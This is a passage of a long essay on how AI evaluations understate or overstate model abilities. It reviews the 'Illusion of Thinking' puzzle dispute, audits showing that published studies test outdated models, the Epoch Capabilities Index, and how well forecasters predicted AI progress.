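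He also criticises the reverse mistake of treating fluent writing as evidence that a model has beliefs or desires. Doing a task well shows competence at that task, but it takes a separate argument to show that the system has aims of its own.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. The distinction is associated with Noam Chomsky, who used it in the 1960s to explain why fluent speakers make slips. Someone who gets lost halfway through a very long sentence still knows English, but is tired or distracted, or can't hold it all in memory.

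A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because something about the test got in the way, such as unclear instructions or an awkward answer format. Enthusiasts can abuse this distinction by blaming any failure on the test. The remedy is to name the suspected obstacle, remove it and run the test again. If the model still fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested, for example, whether models preferred the correct verb form in nested sentences. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty", "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" goes with "man", so a reader has to keep track of one pair while processing the other inside it. The models almost always preferred the correct form when the inner noun and its verb were close together. When three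 more words separated them, as "near the cabinet" does here, the models chose the wrong form more often than the right one. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' handling of grammar was brittle compared with people's.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the human participants, whose results came from earlier work, had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences themselves. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), he gave DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a short prompt containing a few examples, which was much less material than the people had been given. Chinchilla then consistently outperformed the people. It also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment.

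Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. The results suggested that, on the hardest sentences, people may have started out no better than chance and improved with practice. If so, the original study compared practised people with unpractised models, and its result is weak evidence about which of them can handle nesting.

The examples may have taught Chinchilla the skill on the spot rather than revealed a skill it already had, but the practice sessions may have done the same for the people, so this possibility does not restore the difference between them. Chinchilla's success on deeper sentences also suggests that it was doing more than copying the examples. Because Chinchilla was far larger than older models such as GPT-2, the retest does not show that those models would have succeeded with the same help. It shows only that their failure was a poor basis for a conclusion about language models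 in general.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same issue drew much more attention in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" on hard puzzles. The researchers worked at Apple. They wanted to avoid standard mathematics tests, whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, so they chose four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps:

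- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row have to change places.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

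Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered without long reasoning. They gave the models up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) and collected 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model scored about zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Telling the models the method for solving a puzzle did not help.

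Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". The summary on Apple's website said the results raised "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year dropped "crucial" and "true".

#### The objections

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, was written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It pointed out that the models had scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, and a boat that size cannot get six or more pairs across.

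Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write their answers. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the list. Lawsen puts the cost at about ten tokens per move, which gives the following lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
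| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks but not eight, where the models were already failing. The first version of Lawsen's reply calculated that models would reach the limit with far fewer disks, because it assumed that they wrote out the whole list again at every step. In the revised version, Lawsen admitted that this assumption was wrong and that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen's new explanation was that models chose to stop early. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

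To test this, Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, placed the Apple paper in a long history of similar claims about neural networks and urged readers to rule out mundane explanations first. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw the Apple paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions people use to catch models out. He thought the models' usefulness was a separate question.

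#### The defence

Sukhareva, who defended Apple's paper in *On Illusion of Thinking*, called the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles its biggest weakness, but noted that accuracy had already dropped sharply at three pairs, a solvable case. Marcus, who also defended the paper, concentrated on the Tower of Hanoi in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Computer scientists had solved that puzzle with conventional programs by about 1957. He saw the models' failure at eight disks as the latest sign that neural networks struggle with cases unlike their training data, a problem he had been describing since 1998, though he granted that they had improved somewhat since then.

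Marcus's claim was about what language models can do "on their own", so the computer program doesn't refute it. A defender can add that solutions to the Tower of Hanoi appear in many programming textbooks, and a model may have recalled one. Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the method did not help. This is also awkward for Lawsen, because it suggests that the models could not carry out a procedure even when they were given it.

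#### The retest

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed experiments. For the Tower of Hanoi, they had models solve the puzzle in stages and also work on it together, so that no single answer had to be very long. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

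Each side was therefore right about one puzzle. Lawsen's explanation of the River Crossing scores held up once the obstacle was removed, at least for the larger puzzles. The explanation for the Tower of Hanoi did not fully hold up, since much of the failure remained when the answers were shorter. Sukhareva's point about three pairs also stands, and it is compatible with success on 100 pairs. A puzzle with 100 pairs is solvable only if the boat has at least four seats, which lets the travellers repeat a simple routine. Three pairs with a two-seat boat have much less room for error.

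The remaining finding, narrower than the one people argued about, is that reasoning models of early and mid-2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves without a mistake. That matters to anyone who needs a long procedure carried out exactly and cannot let the model use code. It is weak evidence that the models could not reason, because small slips add up over a long answer. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of writing 2,550 tokens perfectly is 0.999²⁵⁵⁰, or about 8%. Sukhareva objects that such calculations treat errors as independent, whereas somebody who has found the pattern should find the later moves easier. The objection is fair, so the calculation cannot show that slips caused the collapse, but it does show that a score near zero on the whole puzzle is compatible with very high accuracy on each step.

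### High scores that show less than they seem to

A model can pass a test without having the general ability the test is meant to measure, as BERT did when it relied on giveaway words. Bender and Koller therefore ask researchers to analyse a system's successes as carefully as its errors, and to test it on several tasks, since a system that had learned what words mean should do well on all of them.

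Shojaee and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 paper, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse. The most likely explanation is that some of the 2024 questions and answers were in the models' training data. Part of the 2024 score would then come from memory, and anyone who had used it to predict how the models would handle new problems would have been too optimistic.

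The models' results on the puzzles were similarly uneven. Some could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at much shorter planning problems. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. Lawsen replied that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World offers many possible moves at each step. Both accounts imply that success at the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of general planning ability.

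The same doubt applies to Lawsen's 15-disk program. It shows that the models could produce a correct solution to a famous puzzle, which is enough for someone who wants it solved. A tester who wanted to find out whether the models could also devise a method would have to change the rules, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and check that no published solution fitted the new version.

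## How far published evaluations trail current models

Bowman's evidence that researchers kept testing superseded models such as BERT came from two small samples of conference papers. Three audits from 2026 cover the much larger literature that followed ChatGPT. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares the models tested in thousands of papers with the best models available at the time. The other two examine evaluation lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it.

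### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers need a common scale to measure how far one model is behind another, but many pairs of models have never been tested on the same benchmarks. Gringras and Salahshoor used an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from scores on many benchmarks. The method is similar to comparing students who sat different exams: if enough students sat both, an examiner can work out which exam was harder and compare everyone else.

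Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the known benchmark scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only the differences between these scaled scores are meaningful.

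The practical meaning of a ten-point difference depends on the benchmark. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4 on the index) but different slopes.

| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The index can also be interpreted in terms of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of this length. A ten-point gain would then mean going from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks.

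Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They accept that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test that uses images. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to measure four separate abilities instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

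A model that is ten points behind is weaker on average across Epoch's benchmarks, but it could be much further behind, or hardly behind at all, on the medical or legal task in a particular paper.

### The gap in 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts for papers in which researchers tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. This left 18,574 papers. Two people checked a sample of the model's classifications.

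For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the index score of the most capable model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In 17% of the papers there was no gap, because the researchers had tested the best model available.

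The gap widened by an average of 4.07 points a year. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models researchers tested improved about two thirds as fast. Part of the widening may reflect faster progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. With that speedup, the gap in points would have grown even if researchers had always tested models that were ten months out of date.

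The gap also widened unevenly. The median was 12.63 points in 2023, the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It dropped to 2.21 in 2024, when GPT-4 had become the usual model to test, and rose to 14.01 for papers published from 2025 onwards. It also varied by type of publication, from 2.91 points in preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, to 12.63 in journal articles.

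#### Uncertain dates

The main weakness of the 10.45 figure is that Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to guess when the tests took place. They could obtain the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a testing date. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Different assumptions change the result a great deal.

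| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (index points) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This is close to the last row of the table, so the true delay may often be nearer a year than six months. Researchers who record their dates may also be more careful about which models they test. Medical papers gave a date much more often than programming papers did, so the 746 are not a typical selection.

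The delay between testing and publication affects who is responsible for the gap. If most tests were run a year before publication, researchers were choosing fairly good models and publishing was slow. The delay makes little difference to readers, who see the paper only when it comes out. The first row of the table treats nearly every test as if it happened on publication day, so its figure of almost 15 points is a reasonable estimate of how far behind the tested models were by then.

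#### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the main model was "ChatGPT" with no version given. Gringras and Salahshoor counted these as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model. When they instead assumed the researchers had used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, the median gap for the whole collection fell to 2.21 points. The gap was 9.01 points when they assigned versions by date and by whether the paper mentioned a paid subscription.

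The full text of 189 papers named the version, which made it possible to check the original assumption. The assumption had overstated the gap in 119 of these papers and was right in the other 70. But the researchers had still often used an old model, and substituting the correct versions left the overall median at 10.45. The lowest estimate is probably too low, because many people who wrote "ChatGPT" had not used its best version.

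Researchers could also often have chosen a stronger model from the same family. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 4,014 such papers and put the median difference between the tested model and the stronger one at 12.63 points. This result is fragile because most of the papers involved one pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The audit was meant to include only pairs released within 90 days of each other, and these two came out 91 days apart. Correcting GPT-4's release date excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

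The audit is good evidence that published tests usually involve models well behind the best ones, but weaker evidence of exactly how far behind they are. The gap remained positive under every assumption about dates and on two other scales of model ability.

#### Settings that researchers leave out

Even a test of a new model can understate the model's abilities, for example if the testers leave its reasoning mode off. Of the papers that tested models with such a mode, 2.2% mentioned the setting in the abstract, and 21.2% of those available in full mentioned it anywhere in the text. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the models had access to tools. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to address these omissions.

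Small shortfalls in an evaluation's setup can compound. Suppose that nine choices affect a result, including the model, its reasoning mode, its tools and the wording of the prompt, and that each reduces performance to 95% of what it could have been. If the effects multiply, measured performance is 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the best possible. At 90% for each choice, it is 39%.

Gringras and Salahshoor apply this to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and make nine changes that each lower it, ending at 9.9%. They warn that the factors are not really independent, since extra reasoning, for example, can partly make up for missing software. Three of the nine reductions come from published scores, but in each case the model changed as well as the setting. The other six are estimates. The example shows how a careless test could greatly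 understate what a model can do, but nobody has measured a loss of that size in a typical paper.

#### Conclusions about "AI" in general

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. The automatic reader missed about a quarter of these abstracts, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected its count using 231 papers that people had also labelled. The estimate would have been 50.2% with one person's labels alone and 58.6% with the other's. The odds of an abstract drawing such conclusions rose by about 23% a year.

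The audit counts positive general conclusions, such as "AI shows promise in tutoring", as well as negative ones. A general conclusion can be justified, but the audit does not distinguish one based on many leading models from one based on a single weak model. To find the worst cases, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers with three faults: a model at least 12 points behind, inadequate testing or reporting of settings, and a general conclusion without a human comparison. Of the papers in fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% had all three. The share rose to 36.8% under a looser definition, in which either a general conclusion or a missing comparison was enough for the third fault.

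### Negative and positive papers

Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. This would have strongly supported the charge of underclaiming, because sceptical findings would have come disproportionately from weak models.

After adjustment for field, year and journal, the models in negative papers were on average 0.29 points closer to the frontier, not further from it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, which includes zero, so there may be no difference. Any overall difference is probably tiny compared with the median gap of about ten points.

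The average may combine opposite patterns in journal articles and preprints. Journal articles with negative conclusions were 0.90 points further behind the frontier than those with positive conclusions, while negative preprints were 1.72 points closer to it than positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor made 14 such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The automatic labels for negative and positive conclusions also agreed with human judgement slightly less often than the researchers had planned.

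This result counts against the idea that researchers reach negative conclusions because they test weaker models than their more enthusiastic colleagues. But as Bowman pointed out, the failures of old models are a less reliable guide to new models than their successes are. The lag between published evaluations and current models can therefore leave readers with too low an opinion of current models, even though it affects positive and negative papers equally.

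*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 14,648 papers from 2022 to early 2025 that discussed the limitations of language models. By early 2025 these made up more than 30% of all papers on language models in its collection. The count doesn't show whether the criticisms are right, and many of the papers are not really about limitations. People read a sample of 445 papers and found that 277 mentioned a limitation, but 169 of these did so only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. That fits the suggestion from one of Bowman's early readers that researchers often play down existing systems to promote their own.

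### Medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the delay in time instead of index points in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 that named a model with a known release date in the title or abstract, they counted the quarters from the release of the newest model family named to publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026.

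The first figure was bound to be low because ChatGPT was only a few months old. Some of the later increase was automatic, since a discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. Researchers avoided 56% of that increase by moving to newer models. The lag still grew in months, so faster progress in AI cannot fully explain the widening gap, at least in medicine.

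The most rigorous studies, randomised trials, were among the furthest behind. In these trials, researchers assign people to different treatments or tools by chance, which is the strongest common way to find out whether something works. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Of the trials, 62% used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Half of the trial papers did not give the model version. The figures for trials are rough because there were only 58.

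Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families still under development, they found that trials were no further behind than other research. But this comparison included only 22 trials, and it may hide the effect of slowness because it leaves out many of the trials that a long delay made outdated. For example, a team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was new, and published its trial in 2025 would be excluded for having tested a discontinued family.

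Whatever causes the delay, a doctor who sensibly gives most weight to randomised trials will often be relying on evidence about models that are nearly two years old.

### Forty papers examined one by one

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined only 40 studies, which appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study came out, with medians of 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 studies, researchers had tested at least one model whose developer had already released a successor. In three, they had clearly repeated some of their tests with a newer model.

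Iacono found candidate studies with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, deliberately chose studies of many different kinds, and coded them alone, all in two days. Iacono acknowledges that a sample like this cannot show how common the problem is. The difference between journals and preprints also might not hold in other samples. All 40 studies included an OpenAI model, perhaps partly because of how Iacono searched.

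The sample is more useful for its individual cases, which readers can check because Iacono published the details of all 40. One article appeared three days after the journal accepted it, but the newest model it tested was about 287 days old, so faster publication after acceptance would have made almost no difference. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old, so a recent preprint does not always test recent models.

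Iacono also distinguishes the age of a model from what he calls "claim currency", which is how well a conclusion holds up after the technology changes. A ranking of the best models can be out of date after one new release. A finding about whether students trust chatbots may last much longer, although it depends partly on which chatbot the students used.

### Why an old result can still be right

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they do not know how many of the conclusions would change. Some probably would. Iacono notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified and its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though the test conditions also differed. A newer model would change the result very little on a task that the older model already did nearly perfectly.

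Sometimes an older model is the right one to test. A hospital that uses a cheap older model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how well that model works. A study of that model would be useful to the hospital despite having a large gap on the index. Its conclusion would be misleading only if someone used it to say what AI in general can do.

### Errors that make models look better than they are

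Out-of-date tests tend to understate what current models can do, but other common faults in testing tend to overstate it. The best known is contamination, the leaking of test items into training data. This can happen when people publish a test online or type its questions into a chatbot whose developer keeps the conversations. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies in which Balloccu and colleagues found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models within a year.

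*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reports that on SciEval, a collection of science questions, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the publicly available physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. Contamination may not account for the whole difference, because the new questions may also have been harder in other ways. Using the 65% to measure AI's ability in physics in 2026 may still introduce two errors, since the score may be too high for GPT-4 and GPT-4 is far behind current models. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

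Fodor also notes that developers design and train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which can raise scores without improving anything else as much. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own index may overestimate models whose developers focused on the tests it includes. If this inflates the newest models' scores most, the gap that Gringras and Salahshoor measured is larger than the real difference in ability.

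A benchmark may also fail to measure what its name suggests. Fodor cites interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about language models, most of whom doubted that the scores were very relevant to real tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch published reviews of eight benchmarks in October 2026. Epoch rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and did not have enough information to judge the other four. Such flaws can lower a model's score as well as raise it, because a model that answers a question correctly loses a mark if the official answer is wrong.

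These are good reasons not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of general ability. Fodor goes further and concludes that language models "do not have robust competence" in many language and reasoning tasks. The paper appeared in 2025, after OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models, but much of the evidence for this conclusion comes from tests of GPT-4, ChatGPT and even BERT. Bowman complained about this habit of relying heavily on older systems to make claims about language models in general.

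Tests of the newest models on ordinary work are the hardest evidence for an enthusiast to dismiss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. The month before, Epoch's staff had given six models eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate their jobs.

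Evaluation lag cannot explain these results, because the models tested were among the best available. The tests have other limits, since they cover one organisation's work and use a standard it set. A model that falls short of a good employee can also still save that employee a lot of time. But someone who had seen only the index might have expected the top models to pass.

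## Whose predictions have held up, on ability and on impact

If low opinions of language models mislead people about the future, as Bowman argues, people who hold those opinions should tend to make worse forecasts. This is hard to check, because few critics of hype attach dates or probabilities to their claims. The best available evidence is a 2022 survey of researchers' opinions, several forecasting exercises, and the track records of a few people who made public predictions.

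### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the field from May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. Bowman helped organise it. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers with ACL, the field's professional association. That was about 5% of all the researchers who had done so. Americans made up 58% of this group but only 35% of ACL's members, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

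Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing that it could. The figure was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. 57% thought that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do whatever people can. The organisers deliberately left "understand" and "AGI" undefined, so some of the disagreement may have been about words. Even so, Michael and colleagues advise researchers not to take either view for granted when they address the whole field. That advice counts equally against the flat denial of understanding in the "stochastic parrots" paper and against the assumption that models can understand.

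The survey also asked people to guess what their colleagues thought. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, would be sufficient to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% did, the largest error of this kind in the survey. A researcher who thinks half the field overestimates scaling has more reason to publish a corrective than one who knows that only about one in six agrees with the statement. This gives some support to Bowman's view that underclaiming is a reaction to hype, although the survey didn't ask respondents why they wrote what they did.

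Later progress does not prove the 83% wrong, because the statement was about resources that could exist at any time this century, and developers have since added new training methods as well as more computing power. Even the survey's questions with deadlines are still open. For example, 30% of respondents expected NLP funding and jobs to fall to half their peak or less within ten years, or by 2032.

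### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In a tournament held from June to October 2022, 169 people attached dates and probabilities to their views, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", who have a proven record of predicting events but usually no special knowledge of the subject.

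By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including several about AI. For four of the AI questions, the institute's retrospective, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
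| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

#### What a 2.3% forecast does and does not prove

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters often measure this kind of miss with the Brier score:

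Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast therefore scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 0.023, so they scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. The experts scored 0.84, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

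A score of 0.95 is terrible, but it does not show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence failed to match how often things happened. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to each of a great many events. About one in 43 will happen, and the forecaster will score 0.95 on each of those and 0.0005 on each of the rest. The average will be about 0.02, far better than the 0.25 of somebody who always says 50%. The Olympiad may have been the one case in 43, or the superforecasters may have been much too confident about AI in general, and a single event is not enough to tell which.

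The experts gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%, so the result favours the experts. The other three results do too. If the four had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities. But faster progress in AI would have made all four more likely, so it is fairer to count them as one large misjudgement of the pace than as four separate ones.

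#### The rest of the questions

The forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

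Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Expecting nothing dramatic is therefore sensible in most subjects, but it failed badly on AI.

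This is evidence that low expectations of AI led to poor forecasts between 2022 and 2025. It is weaker evidence against the deflationary critique, because nobody recorded whether the superforecasters thought models merely parrot text. They may have applied a forecasting rule that works for most other subjects.

### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, people accused him of believing the companies' hype. Yet in August 2025 he predicted that the best score on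 FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September of that year.

Forecasts over shorter periods were often much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on the mathematics test FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also too low on a test of simple computer use, by 12.6 points, and on a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

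The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis.

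Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This is close to the deflationary idea that models only recombine what they have read, and it contributed to a bad forecast by someone otherwise optimistic about AI. His forecast is better evidence for Bowman's concern than the Olympiad result, because he explained his reasoning.

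### Sceptics and optimists side by side

Individual records are harder to judge than a tournament, because people choose what to predict and readers remember predictions selectively. The table gives some of the clearer cases, taken from Todd; *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts by both optimists and sceptics; Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026); and two articles by Marcus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) and *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

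| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning will be better than radiologists within five years | By 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | Hundreds of millions of people will talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Right, and if anything too low |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | By 2026, rival political groups will use entirely separate technology | Mostly wrong |
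| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong; in August 2026 he made a similar forecast for the end of 2027 |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | Did not happen; AI solved one the next year |
| Victor Taelin | His company will have an AI by the end of 2025 that proves theorems as well as he does | Wrong |
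| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No single system will do more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus | Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast of AI breakthroughs in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong by autumn 2026 |

The Brier score penalises optimists as well as sceptics. McLau gave a 60% chance to something that did not happen, so he scored (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. That is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a forecast of 50%, but much better than the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. Musk gave no probability, and he has replaced a missed date with a later one. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars each time and says he got no reply.

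#### Gary Marcus

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which extra size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As an example of poor common sense, he described giving GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drinks it and dies. Marcus thought reliable AI would need to combine neural networks with the older technique of manipulating symbols by explicit rules.

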